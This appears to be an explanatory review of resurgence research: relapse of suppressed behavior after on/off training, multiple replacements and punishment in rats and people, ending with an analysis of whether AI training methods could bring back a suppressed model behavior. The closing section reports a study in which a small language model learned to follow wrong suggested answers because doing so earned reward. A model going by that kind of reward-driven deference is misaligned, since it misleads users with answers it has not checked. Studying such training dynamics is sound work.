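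*Resurgence as Choice in Context* compared on/off training with five lengths of treatment with constant reward. *Examination of alternative-response discrimination training and resurgence in rats* (Browning and Shahan, 2021) reports that resurgence was smaller after on/off training than after any of the five. Shahan and colleagues note that as few as three cycles of rewarded and unrewarded sessions can reduce resurgence substantially, and that more cycles add little. This fits RaC2, whose learning curves flatten after about three sessions. Sweeney and Shahan's pigeons may be an exception, because earlier sessions without reward for the replacement seemed to have no effect on them.

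### Shorter unrewarded sessions

All earlier experiments on this training used rewarded and unrewarded sessions of equal length. A child treated this way would spend as much time asking without being rewarded as asking and being rewarded. In their 2025 experiment, Shahan and colleagues tested whether shorter unrewarded sessions would protect against resurgence equally well.

All 49 rats had 25 baseline sessions, 13 treatment sessions and seven half-hour test sessions. Ten rats went through the standard procedure, in which the new lever gave food throughout treatment. For the other 39, neither lever gave food in the six even-numbered treatment sessions. The rewarded sessions lasted 30 minutes, and the length of the unrewarded ones depended on the group. The group whose unrewarded sessions got longer had nine rats, and each of the other groups had ten.

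| Length of each unrewarded session | Total unrewarded time | Pressing on the old lever in the first test session |
|---|---|---|
| No such sessions | 0 minutes | Rose |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | Rose, and was not reliably lower than with no unrewarded sessions |
| 15 minutes | 90 minutes | Rose, but was reliably lower than with no unrewarded sessions |
| 5 minutes at first, 30 by the end | 105 minutes | No reliable rise |
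| 30 minutes | 180 minutes | No reliable rise |

Shahan and colleagues conclude that the last two arrangements eliminated resurgence. That is true of the group averages for the whole session, but some rats in these groups pressed the old lever more, mostly in the first ten minutes. Even ten minutes could be dangerous if the old behavior were a child hitting his head.

The results also don't show a threshold between 5 and 15 minutes. Only the 15-minute group pressed reliably less than the rats with constant reward, but the 5-minute and 15-minute groups did not differ reliably from each other. An exponential curve describes the group averages well, with less resurgence as the unrewarded sessions get longer. Because the curve flattens, cutting these sessions from 30 minutes to 15 weakened the protection only slightly.

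The lengthening schedule could appeal to therapists because it starts with short unrewarded sessions, but the gradual lengthening may have added nothing. The unrewarded sessions averaged 17.5 minutes, and the result was roughly what the curve would give for that length. A comparison group with unrewarded sessions of a constant 17.5 minutes would test whether the lengthening had any effect.

### The old behavior during treatment

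On/off training is meant to prevent a larger relapse later, but it may cause small ones during treatment. Rats with shorter unrewarded sessions pressed the old lever more in those sessions than in the rewarded ones. Rats with 30-minute unrewarded sessions pressed it more only in the first five minutes, so their average for the whole session was not higher.

Even so, the total number of presses on the old lever during treatment did not differ reliably between groups, but the totals cover different amounts of time. Treatment lasted 390 minutes for the rats with constant reward and only 240 for those with 5-minute unrewarded sessions, so similar totals mean a higher rate in the shorter treatment. The rats with 30-minute unrewarded sessions are the fairest comparison, because their treatment also lasted 390 minutes. They did not press the old lever reliably more than the rats with constant reward.

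Smith and Greer had a more favorable result with adults recruited online for a computer task. On/off training produced fewer unrewarded responses in total during treatment than constant reward did.

The result in rats may depend on how often the old behavior had earned food. Earlier experiments with rats used VI 30 s for the old lever, and the rats pressed it more in unrewarded sessions, even when the sessions lasted half an hour. Shahan and colleagues used VI 10 s and suspect that the richer schedule made pressing fade faster once neither lever gave food. If they are right, on/off training could provoke more of the old behavior in someone who had been rewarded for it less often.

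Rats in every on/off group also pressed the new lever less in total than rats with constant reward. They slowed down when it gave no food and sped up when the food came back. Shahan and colleagues consider this pattern desirable, because a child would ask for things when asking works and stop when it doesn't. It could be a problem if a parent is merely slow to respond, since the child might give up too soon.

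### What the RaC2 fit shows

With one set of five free parameters, RaC2 accounted for 94 percent of the variance across all five groups, but this is little evidence that the model predicts resurgence itself. Only five of the 205 data points are rates of pressing on the old lever in the first test session, one for each group. Many of the others record large changes that any adequate theory must reproduce, such as the near disappearance of pressing on the old lever. The researchers fitted the logarithms of the response rates, which gives low rates more influence, but a model could still miss the five first-session points and account for most of the variance.

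The fit also can't show why longer unrewarded sessions protect better. In RaC2, the effect depends on the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded time, which limits how much the rats can learn from the signals. But the rewarded sessions were always 30 minutes long, so the ratio increased only when the number of unrewarded minutes did, and either could be responsible.

Researchers could test whether protection against resurgence depends on the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded time or on the number of unrewarded minutes by giving rats 15-minute sessions of each kind. If the ratio matters, these rats should be about as well protected as those with 30-minute sessions of each kind. If the number of unrewarded minutes matters, they should do no better than the rats that had 15 unrewarded minutes for every 30 rewarded ones.

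A new group with 10-minute unrewarded sessions could also test the model's linear relation between ratio and ceiling, which gives a ceiling of 5.23 for sessions of that length.

### Marking the unrewarded periods with a signal

Browning and Shahan describe two small clinical studies that tested whether the signals therapists use in schedule thinning can by themselves protect against resurgence. In the first, Fuhrman and colleagues used a green card to show two children when asking would work and a red card to show when it wouldn't. The researchers then stopped rewarding requests and left the red card in view. Destructive behavior returned much less than after treatment without cards. The children had also earned fewer rewards during treatment with the cards, which might explain the difference. Fisher's group corrected for this in 2020 with four participants and again found much less destructive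 behavior when the signal was present.

Browning and Shahan could not reproduce this protection in rats. They first rewarded presses on one lever on VI 30 s for 20 sessions. During the next 25 sessions, a second lever alternated about every minute between giving food on VI 5 s and giving none. A steady light and tone marked one kind of period, and a flashing light and pulsing tone marked the other. By the end, the rats pressed the second lever almost three times as fast when the signal meant food.

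In the larger of two experiments, Browning and Shahan then stopped all food and divided 28 rats into four groups. In the first test session, rats that saw and heard only the signal for no food pressed the old lever 3.8 times a minute, compared with 3.3 for rats given only the signal for food and 4.9 for rats given neither signal. These differences were not statistically reliable. For the fourth group, the two signals alternated as in training, and the rats pressed at similar rates during each.

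By the usual definition, the signal for no food prevented resurgence, because pressing on the old lever did not rise reliably above its level under that signal at the end of treatment. But that level was already 2.8 presses a minute, compared with 0.7 under the signal for food. The rats had never stopped pressing the old lever when the new one gave no food, so there was less room for an increase. With only seven rats per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

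These rats spent at least six hours with the new lever unrewarded, about twice as long as the rats with 30-minute unrewarded sessions in the 2025 experiment. Rats may therefore learn less from many one-minute interruptions than from a few long ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because the schedules differed and Browning and Shahan had no group with constant reward.

### Teaching several replacements

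Teaching more than one replacement may also protect against resurgence. If a child can hand over a card, press a button or use a speech device, the child still has other ways to ask when one fails. Earlier results were mixed. Three adults with developmental disabilities showed less resurgence after learning several responses, but results varied in two people treated for challenging behavior. A comparison between groups of adults without a diagnosis found more use of the replacements but no difference in resurgence.

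In *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior*, Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues (2025) divided eight people referred to a clinic for severe challenging behavior into four pairs. They taught one member of each pair three ways to ask for a reward and the other member one way, and kept the number of rewards within each pair about equal. In three test sessions, they stopped rewarding both the challenging behavior and every way of asking.

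The challenging behavior returned in five of the eight participants, three who had learned three ways to ask and two who had learned one. Among those whose challenging behavior returned in the first test session, it increased by an average of 2.0 responses a minute after training with three replacements and 3.3 after training with one. The difference was far from statistically significant, but with so few participants the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Participants with three replacements also took longer to resume the challenging behavior, 35 seconds on average compared with 12, but that difference was not significant either and would give a parent little extra time to respond.

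Loder-Lafferty and colleagues think that having several replacements may at least make people keep asking for longer, because asking looked more persistent within the first test session in three of the four pairs. But averaged over all three sessions, the participant with three replacements asked less often than the one with a single replacement in three pairs, at 0.26, 0.31 and 0.13 times a minute compared with 0.60, 0.53 and 0.40. In the remaining pair, the two rates were similar, but the participant with one replacement could use it only in the first session.

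The lack of protection makes sense if people have to learn what happens when no replacement works. The therapists taught the three ways of asking one after another and stopped rewarding the earlier ones while they taught the next. Participants therefore learned that one way of asking could fail but another always worked. They did not learn from this training that the challenging behavior would also fail when every way of asking did.

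Having several replacements may still help when only one fails, though this experiment was not designed to test that. Two participants lost the use of a speech device after it broke during the first test session. One of them could still ask in two other ways, but the second had no alternative. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues suggest teaching a simple backup, such as a card, to people who rely on a device.

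### The cost of leaving requests unanswered

On/off training has better experimental support than teaching several replacements, but most of that support comes from rats and from people doing short computer tasks. The clinical evidence is sparse. Shahan and colleagues cite one study of long-term treatment for destructive behavior, and Mitteer and colleagues directly compared four other ways to reduce resurgence, but not on/off training. The training is also riskier in the clinic than with rats, because a child who goes back to hitting during training may injure someone.

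The records of Briggs and colleagues give some idea of the risk, although their therapists thinned rewards gradually instead of using on/off training. Destructive behavior increased in 21 of 42 thinning steps when it had earned an escape from demands, and in 10 of 27 when it had earned attention. Whole sessions without reward would be a more abrupt change than many of these steps.

Lowering the reward in alternate sessions would be gentler than stopping it, but this did not reduce resurgence in Ritchey's online experiments. Therapists could start with short unrewarded periods, but they would probably have to lengthen them, because sessions that stayed at five minutes did not reliably protect the rats from resurgence.

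## Whether penalizing the old behavior prevents its return

An experimenter can suppress an old behavior by rewarding a replacement, by no longer rewarding the old behavior, by penalizing it with something like a shock or a lost point, or by combining these methods. Adding a penalty usually suppresses the behavior faster, but speed is a poor guide to how long the behavior stays suppressed. That depends on what happens when the penalty stops or the replacement is no longer rewarded.

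### When the shocks stop

In 1944 William Estes gave rats shocks for pressing a lever that no longer produced food. The shocks made pressing fall faster, but pressing increased again when the shocks stopped. According to Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023), this result contributed to the view that reward and punishment work differently, with punishment suppressing behavior only indirectly and temporarily.

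In Azrin and Holz's explanation, the shocks worked as a signal that no food was available. If they were right, the recovery came from combining shocks with extinction, and penalties given while a lever still produces food might not have the same result.

A change of place can also undo the effect of a penalty. Bouton and Schepers trained rats to press a lever for food in one chamber, then gave them occasional shocks for pressing in another. The rats pressed less in the second chamber, but pressed more again when they were put back in the first.

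### Shocks combined with a replacement

Rawson and Leitenberg studied punishment and a rewarded alternative together in rats in 1973. The rats first pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule. When those presses stopped producing food, a second lever began to produce it. One group also received a half-second shock of 0.25 milliamperes for pressing the old lever, and another group received none. For the next 15 sessions, neither lever produced food or shocks. The two groups pressed the old lever about equally often, so the shocks had no visible lasting benefit.

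Kestner, Redner, Watkins and Poling reported the opposite in 2015. They used a stronger shock, 0.6 milliamperes, and their rats' replacement behavior was poking their noses into an opening for food. In the five test sessions, one of the five shocked rats pressed the old lever more than at the end of treatment, compared with four of the five unshocked rats. With groups this small, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

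The experiments differed in several ways besides the strength of the shock. Rawson and Leitenberg tested their rats for longer and used two levers instead of a lever and a nose poke. Throughout their experiment, the old lever also kept producing food during separate periods, which could have encouraged the rats to return to it.

### Losing points instead

Therapists almost never use shocks, but they sometimes take away tokens or points, a penalty known as response cost. Okouchi (2015), in *Resurgence of Two-Response Sequences Punished by Point-Loss Response Cost in Humans*, tested its effects on 24 students in Japan. The students touched white squares on a screen to earn points worth five yen (about four US cents) per 100.

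Half of the students earned 100 points on a VI 10 s schedule for touching two particular squares in the right order. The other half skipped this phase. All students then earned points on a VI 2 s schedule for touching a different pair of squares, and half of the students in each set also lost 100 points whenever they touched the first pair in order. This made four groups of six. In the test, students neither earned nor lost points for touching the squares.

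Students who had earned points for the old sequence gave it up faster if they lost points for performing it. When the points for the new sequence ended, they went back to the old one at about the same rate whether or not they had lost points for it. All ten students who had never earned points for the old sequence and had not performed it in the last treatment session also tried it in the first test session. But both groups that had earned points for it performed it more often than students who never had, so their return was more than a general search for something that worked.

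The penalty was mild, though. A student could earn back the lost points within seconds by using the new sequence, and some students lost points only once. So little experience of a small penalty might well have no lasting effect.

In *A parametric manipulation and meta-analysis of target-response punishment on resurgence*, Martinez-Perez, Ritchey and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the penalty for the old behavior. People recruited online earned 100 points per reward. During treatment, they lost 1, 100, 320 or 1,000 points, depending on their group, for each response on the old button. Larger losses suppressed the old behavior more during treatment but did not affect how much it returned once both rewards and losses ended.

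Kestner, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Resurgence Following Response Cost in a Human-Operant Procedure*, compared treatment with and without a penalty in the same people. Three students clicked on a black circle and a white circle moving around a screen. At first only clicks on the black circle earned points, and then only clicks on the white one did. The background changed color every two minutes. During treatment, clicking the black circle lost the student a point when the background was red but not when it was blue.

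The penalty suppressed clicking on the black circle faster and more completely, but all three students clicked it again under both colors when the points and penalties ended. The table shows their clicks on the black circle during the test, totaled across two runs of the experiment.

| Student | Blue background (no earlier penalty) | Red background (earlier penalty) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 416 | 443 |
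| B | 401 | 373 |
| C | 153 | 172 |

The totals are 970 and 988, so the earlier penalty made almost no difference. The design partly explains this. A student who discovered that clicks carried no penalty under one color could expect the same under the other two minutes later. The experiment also included no circle that had never earned points, so some of the clicks may have been a search for anything that worked. The students received course credit for their time, not their scores, so they lost little by continuing to click.

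### Why the experiments disagree

Okouchi used the students' results to narrow down why the two rat experiments conflicted. The students returned to the old behavior even though their test was short and the old sequence never earned points during treatment. Okouchi therefore considered it implausible that the conflict was due to the longer test in Rawson and Leitenberg's experiment or to its rewards for the old behavior during treatment. The students' results show that an old behavior can return after a penalty without these features, but the features may still have made a difference to the rats.

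Doughty, da Silva and Lattal found more resurgence in pigeons when the two responses took different forms. This counts against the idea that the rats in the 1973 experiment returned to the old response more easily because both of their responses were lever presses. The strength of the shock remains a plausible explanation, though no experiment described here varied it alone.

Martinez-Perez and colleagues also combined their results with those of earlier experiments that used several species and kinds of penalty. They found that penalizing the old behavior reduced it during treatment but had no systematic effect on resurgence. This is the best overall estimate, but most of the penalties were mild, so the average could obscure a lasting effect of strong ones.

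### Separating the penalty from the replacement

Another problem with the experiments that used points is that the penalty ended at the same moment as the reward for the replacement, so either change could have brought the old behavior back. However, people who lost only the replacement's reward returned to the old behavior about as much as people who also had a penalty lifted. If lifting the penalty caused an additional return, the second group should have returned more. Context theory would also predict a greater return in that group, because more had changed for them.

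Still, the penalty might have weakened the old behavior while removing it encouraged people to try that behavior again, and these two effects could have canceled out. A group with a penalty but no replacement behavior can show what happens when only the penalty ends.

*Resurgence of a Target Behavior Suppressed by a Combination of Punishment* (2019) describes an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for food. During treatment, the lever still produced food but also delivered mild foot shocks. One group could also earn food with nose pokes, while the other had no alternative. When the experimenters removed all the food and shocks, only the rats that had lost an alternative went back to pressing the lever.

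Nall and Shahan (2019), in *Resurgence of punishment-suppressed cocaine seeking in rats*, found the same result in rats that pressed levers for cocaine. In a second experiment, they stopped giving food for the alternative behavior but left both the cocaine and the shocks in place. This time neither group resumed pressing.

| What the rats lost in the test | Return to the old lever |
|---|---|
| Shocks, the old lever's reward and the alternative's food | Yes |
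| Shocks and the old lever's reward, with no alternative to lose | No |
| The alternative's food only | No |

The first two rows apply to both food and cocaine, and the third to cocaine only. Losing the alternative seems to have been necessary for the old behavior to return, but it was not enough while pressing still brought shocks. A penalty can therefore prevent resurgence as long as it continues.

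The second row is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rats that had only been shocked lost the lever's own reward when the shocks ended. That loss would normally reduce pressing, so it could have hidden an increase caused by stopping the shocks. These rats may also have pressed more during treatment because they had no alternative, which would have left less room for an increase. In *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, access to sucrose helped rats hold back from cocaine responses that sometimes brought shocks.

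Azrin and Holz's idea could explain why these rats did not recover, although Estes's did. Their levers had produced rewards throughout the shocks, so the end of the shocks could not have signaled that the rewards were back. The idea explains Rawson and Leitenberg's results less easily. Like Estes, they gave shocks only while the old lever produced no food, yet removing the shocks brought back no more lever pressing than the unshocked group showed.

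Penalizing the replacement, rather than the old behavior, can bring the old behavior back. Fontes, Todorov and Shahan (2018) found this using shocks in *Punishment of an alternative behavior generates resurgence*. So a parent who scolds a child for asking at the wrong time could bring back the behavior that asking replaced.

### When the old behavior still pays

Sometimes the reward for the old behavior can't be removed. A parent can't ignore a child who runs into the road for attention, and a treatment clinic can't stop alcohol from having its effects. An alternative that offers something better can still displace the old behavior without extinction or an added penalty. The person may then stop the old behavior without ever learning to expect no reward from it.

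DeWitt and Briggs (2024), in *Evaluation of resurgence following differential reinforcement of alternative behavior*, compared two groups of college students. One group had the usual arrangement, in which the old response stopped earning rewards while an alternative earned them. The other group could still earn rewards for both. Every student showed resurgence. It was somewhat larger in the group that could still earn rewards for the old response, but neither its size nor its persistence differed significantly between the groups.

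Because everyone relapsed, the experiment could not have shown a difference in how many people did. In a master's thesis on the same research, DeWitt (2024) describes several versions of the procedure, involving 60 students in all, that were needed to fix technical and procedural problems. The comparison suggests that extinction is a weak safeguard against relapse, but it does not show that extinction makes no difference.

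In the equivalent experiment with alcohol, Craig, Agnew and colleagues (2024, *Resurgence of ethanol seeking following voluntary abstinence produced by nondrug differential reinforcement*) let rats press a lever for alcohol and then offered them food for not pressing it. Each press still produced alcohol but restarted the wait for food. The rats almost stopped pressing. When the experimenters withheld both the food and the alcohol, pressing increased.

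The rats had been earning very little alcohol by then, so losing it probably didn't cause the increase by itself. The food was the larger loss. RaC can explain the increase if it treats the rats' abstinence as a choice, because they lost food that was worth more than alcohol. But the model calculates value from rewards an animal has earned, so a working lever that goes unpressed loses value just as a disconnected one does. It is unclear whether rats treat the two alike. Craig's group tried several ways of modeling the results in *Abstinence as Choice* (2024) and concluded that the data might not be enough to choose between them.

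Longer abstinence may not help either. *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* describes experiments in which animals choose each day between a drug and tasty food. When the food is no longer offered, they seek methamphetamine more if they have abstained for 21 days rather than one. In the experiments with food rewards, by contrast, longer treatment reduced resurgence slightly or not at all.

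Outside the laboratory, relapse could last longer than in these tests, where the old behavior usually earns nothing and soon fades again. Fleck, Bourret and Jehle point out that problem behavior treated without extinction is likely to earn rewards again if it returns. The person then relearns the behavior, so a brief relapse can become lasting.

### Rewarding the absence of the behavior

Craig and colleagues' rats earned food as long as they did not press the lever, whatever else they did. This is omission training, which behavior analysts call differential reinforcement of other behavior. A teacher might use it by giving a child a token for every five minutes without hitting. It somewhat resembles a penalty, because each hit delays the next token.

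Omission training may be less durable than teaching a specific replacement, because it doesn't give the child another way to get what he wants. Romano and St. Peter compared the two in 2017 and found that the old behavior was more likely to return after omission training. However, the omission group had only one button to press, while the replacement group had two. When the rewards stopped, anyone in the omission group who wanted to do something had to press the old button.

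Georgopoulos (2025), in *A Comparison of Resurgence Following DRA and DRO*, repeated the comparison with the same number of response options in both conditions. Omission training no longer led to more frequent or larger resurgence. The earlier difference could therefore have come from the number of buttons, although one null result does not show that the methods are equally durable.

Even if the old behavior is just as likely to return after either treatment, a therapist may prefer to teach a replacement, because a child who learns to ask for help can use that skill elsewhere.

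### Whether penalties or replacements last longer

The evidence doesn't show whether the effects of a penalty last longer than those of a replacement. Estes's rats resumed pressing when the shocks stopped, while rats in more recent experiments that received shocks and no alternative did not. Every rat that relapsed in the later experiments had received both a penalty and a replacement, so those experiments don't show that a penalty alone is safer than a replacement alone. A fair comparison would need one group with only a penalty and another with only a replacement, both under extinction, with an equal reduction in the old behavior before either measure ended.

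There is better evidence on penalizing the old behavior while rewarding a replacement. Adding the penalty usually speeds up treatment, but on average it neither prevents nor worsens the old behavior's return once the penalty and the rewards have both ended. Strong shocks may be an exception, though the evidence for that comes from ten rats.

Keeping the penalty in force worked in Nall and Shahan's experiment, but someone has to keep enforcing it. A penalty can end when a parent leaves the room, a court order expires, or an AI system finishes the training in which the penalty was applied. The rats faced shocks for as long as they could get cocaine, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the penalty ends but the drug is still available.

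## Which AI training methods could produce the same effect

A rat keeps learning while it presses levers, but most AI systems stop learning when their developers stop training them. Whether a trained network could show resurgence therefore depends on what replaces the third phase, in which neither behavior is rewarded. The old behavior would be expected to return under some training methods but not others.

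### How reward changes a network

A language model's weights are adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to give each possible response to a prompt. During reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and developers score them and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score, called the reward, affects the model only through this adjustment.

Suppose an assistant used to guess what users meant, and its developers then rewarded it for asking a clarifying question instead. Guessing is the old behavior and asking is the replacement, so the first two phases of resurgence have clear equivalents in AI training.

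The third phase is harder to reproduce because a released model usually has fixed weights. If users ignore such an assistant's questions for a year, it will be as likely to ask one at the end of the year as at the start, given the same input. Its questions go unrewarded, but it does not undergo extinction. An agent that kept learning after release could undergo extinction while people use it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

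For a model with fixed weights, the third phase has two possible counterparts.

| Phase | Rat | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old lever gives food | Training rewards the old behavior |
| 2 | Only the second lever gives food | Training rewards only the replacement |
| 3, as further training | Neither lever gives food | Training resumes but rewards neither behavior |
| 3, within a single task | Neither lever gives food | The replacement keeps failing while the weights stay fixed |

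A model can change its behavior within a single task without any change to its weights, because the record of its failures becomes part of its input. Further training changes the weights, and how this affects behavior depends on the learning rule.

The arithmetic in the hypothetical examples below shows how much the rule matters. Each example has an old action, a replacement and "neither", which corresponds to the control response in animal experiments.

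### A learner that stores values

Some reinforcement learning systems store an estimate of how much reward each action brings, called its value. After trying an action, the system moves that action's value part of the way toward the reward it received. Many such systems then choose by a rule called softmax:

P(a) = e^(5V(a)) / Σ e^(5V(i))

P(a) is the probability of action a, V(a) is its value, and the sum covers all three actions. The 5 is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the learner favors the action with the highest value.

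Suppose the old action has a value of 0.2, the replacement has a value of 1, and doing neither has a value of 0. The exponentials of five times these values are 2.7, 148.4 and 1, so the learner takes the old action 1.8 percent of the time. Then the replacement stops earning rewards. If each failure removes a tenth of its remaining value, about 15 failures bring it down to 0.2. The learner now takes the old action 42 percent of the time, although that action's value is still 0.2.

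The old action kept some value because the learner updates an action's value only when it tries that action, and it rarely tried the old one once the replacement paid better. This is a small example of the response prevention hypothesis. It doesn't need the slowly fading memories that RaC depends on, because softmax responds to the difference between values instead of their ratio. Even if both values halved, to 0.1 and 0.5, the old action's share would rise from 1.8 to 11 percent.

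By the standard of the animal experiments, though, the return is only partly specific to the old action. "Neither" also rises, from 0.7 to 16 percent, and the old action is 2.7 times as common as "neither" both before and after the rise. If the old action had lost all its value during treatment, the two would rise by the same amount, and an experimenter would call the result general variability. Later, as the remaining values fall to zero, each action settles at a third of all choices, whereas a rat eventually stops pressing both levers.

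*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) criticizes temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values, because it treats extinction as unlearning and so cannot reproduce renewal. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) argues more broadly that animals suppress an extinguished behavior without unlearning it, and that machine-learning networks don't easily reproduce this. Value learners can reproduce resurgence more easily than renewal. In the example, the old action has lost most of its value, and it returns because the unlearning stopped before it was complete.

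### A learner that adjusts probabilities directly

Language-model developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions without having to store a value for each one. In a simple version, every action has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After each attempt, the old action's score changes by

Δz = α(r − b)(y − p)

Here α is the step size, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected reward. y is 1 if the learner took the old action and 0 if it did not, and p is the old action's current probability.

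If every action gets zero reward and the baseline is zero, the scores never change. The learner keeps choosing the replacement indefinitely, whereas a rat would eventually stop.

A baseline left over from the previous phase does not systematically bring the old action back. Suppose the baseline is still 1, and the probabilities are 2 percent for the old action, 97 percent for the replacement and 1 percent for neither. In 98 of every 100 attempts, on average, the learner does something other than the old action, and each time the old action's score rises by 0.02α. In the other two, it takes the old action, and each time the score falls by 0.98α. The rises and falls both total 1.96α, so the expected update is zero, though chance can move the score in a particular run.

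*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) points out the same property in GRPO, a method many developers use to train language models. GRPO has a model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

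If developers instead penalize the replacement, so that it earns −1 while the other two actions earn zero, and the baseline is zero, the old action's score rises by an average of about 0.019α per attempt and the replacement's falls by 0.029α. The plain learner should therefore return to the old behavior when developers punish the replacement, but not when they merely stop rewarding it. Animals return to the old behavior in both situations, and Fontes and colleagues found the return under punishment in rats.

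Real training often adds terms that this learner lacks. An entropy bonus, for example, rewards a model for varying its choices. With no other reward, it would make the old action more common, but by pushing all three actions toward equal frequency, whatever their history.

### A learner held close to an earlier model

Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference is usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The learner then tries to maximize

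Σ p(a)[r(a) − β log(p(a)/q(a))]

where p(a) is the learner's probability for an action, q(a) is the reference model's, and β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so the quantity in brackets must be the same for every action. It follows that p(a) is proportional to q(a)e^(r(a)/β).

Suppose β is 0.25 and the reference gives the old action a probability of 0.6, the replacement 0.1, and doing neither 0.3. A reward of 1 multiplies an action's weight by e^4, or about 55, and a penalty of 1 divides it by the same number. The weights are then scaled to add up to one.

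| What training rewards or penalizes | Old action | Replacement | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Rewards the replacement by 1 | 9.4% | 85.8% | 4.7% |
| Penalizes the old action by 1 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% |
| Does both | 0.2% | 94.6% | 5.2% |

If developers drop the reward term and continue training with only the KL penalty, the optimum is the reference model, so the old action returns to 60 percent whether they had rewarded the replacement, penalized the old action or done both. Penalizing the old action suppresses it further while the penalty lasts, but doesn't prevent its return afterward.

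The two returns differ, however, when compared with the control. After a rewarded replacement, the old action and "neither" both become 6.4 times as common. After a penalty, the old action rises from 2.7 to 60 percent, while "neither" falls from 73 to 30 percent. The second pattern is closer to the recovery of Estes's rats when the shocks stopped than to resurgence, because the learner had no rewarded replacement to lose.

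The effect depends on which reference model is used. If developers switch to a new one after the replacement has taken over, the pull toward the reference model helps preserve the replacement. The formula also gives only the end point of training, not the time needed to reach it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested a penalty strength of 1, which they describe as far above common values such as 0.04. At 0.04, a reward of 1 for the replacement would cut the old action's optimal share to less than one in ten billion. A learner that updates only from its own attempts would then almost never try the old action, so the return could be too slow to matter in practice.

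### When later training rewards something else

When developers resume training, they usually reward a new skill rather than giving no reward at all. That skill may be unrelated to both the old behavior and its replacement. The old behavior can then become more common if it tends to appear in the responses that earn the new reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be judged from the prompt and response alone, the equation is

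ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, s measures the trait in a given response, and ω is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If 10 percent of responses contain the old behavior and a training step makes those responses 20 percent more likely on average, 12 percent will contain it after the step. If the step changes no probabilities, ω is always 1, so the covariance is zero and the behavior doesn't change, as in the policy-gradient example with a zero baseline.

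In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only a hidden quality of the actions. A trait correlated with this quality became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer, although the reward never depended on either. Training could not create a trait that no action showed.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the models followed nearly every wrong suggestion in later tests. The term "hitchhiking" may understate this result, because a model that could not do the arithmetic earned more by following suggestions that were right half the time than by guessing among four options, which would be right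 a quarter of the time.

The experiment isn't a test of resurgence because it did not first suppress the habit of following suggestions. But it shows how an old behavior could come back during training that doesn't target it. If guessing helps the assistant finish coding tasks quickly, rewarding speed may bring guessing back. A psychologist might call that reacquisition, because the old behavior is helping to earn a reward again. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Fine-tuning experiments test more directly whether a suppressed behavior returns.

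### Simulated organisms

Some artificial learners that are not neural networks have gone through the full three-phase experiment. These learners follow the evolutionary theory of behavior dynamics, which the psychologist McDowell introduced in 2004. In this theory, behaviors compete within an organism's lifetime much as animals compete within a species.

An account from Emory University explains the rules using a population of 100 potential behaviors. Each behavior is a string of ten binary digits that stands for a number from 0 to 1,023. Numbers from 471 to 511 count as one response, such as pressing a left lever, and those from 512 to 552 count as another. All other numbers stand for unrelated behavior.

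At each moment, the organism emits one behavior at random from its population. If that behavior is rewarded, the program chooses parents for the next generation, favoring behaviors whose numbers are close to the rewarded one. If not, it chooses parents at random. Each child takes every digit from one parent or the other with equal probability, and the program then flips one digit in a few of the children. Extinction in this theory is therefore a period of random breeding. The program doesn't penalize unrewarded behaviors, and the organism stores no values.

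In *Examining Resurgence and Repetition with the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics* (2022), Falligant, Hagopian and colleagues put 30 artificial organisms through repeated three-phase experiments. The old behavior returned in 156 of 180 runs (86.7 percent). Redner and colleagues had found resurgence in 87.5 percent of runs with pigeons, but they used only four birds, so the near match could be partly luck.

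Resurgence in the pigeons generally grew as the experiment was repeated, while in the organisms it usually did not change significantly. Falligant and colleagues note that resurgence of a steady size is consistent with several applied studies and with leading models of persistence.

Random breeding might explain some of these returns without any memory of past rewards. In the Emory example, each response covers 41 of the 1,024 numbers, or 4 percent. Strong selection for the replacement could push the old response below that share, and random breeding would then tend to bring it back up even if it had never been rewarded. Comparing the old response with a third class of the same size that was never rewarded would show how much of the return depends on past rewards.

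In *Modeling and quantifying resurgence in the Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics*, Klapes, Falligant and Hagopian (2023) used the same kind of organisms to reproduce a three-phase study of people, then fitted two models based on RaC to the results. After allowing for the models' different numbers of free parameters, the best model was a version of RaC2 with an added idea from choice theory, similar to the misallocation that Podlesnik and colleagues had added for human data.

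This result supports RaC2 as a description but weakens the case for its mechanism. The equations calculate remembered values but also fit organisms that have none, so a good fit to rats can't show that rats store such values.

The organisms also do not show how a neural network would behave. In *Approximating McDowell's Evolutionary Theory of Behavior Dynamics with Stochastic Neural Networks*, Riley (2022) built two networks that encode the population of behaviors in their weights. When tested against twelve known findings about behavior, the networks diverged from the original theory. Random drift in the organisms' populations produced important features of their behavior, and one network came closer to the original when Riley added a small amount of reward at every step. If networks built to copy the theory need this kind of adjustment, there is little reason to expect an ordinary language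 model to match the organisms.

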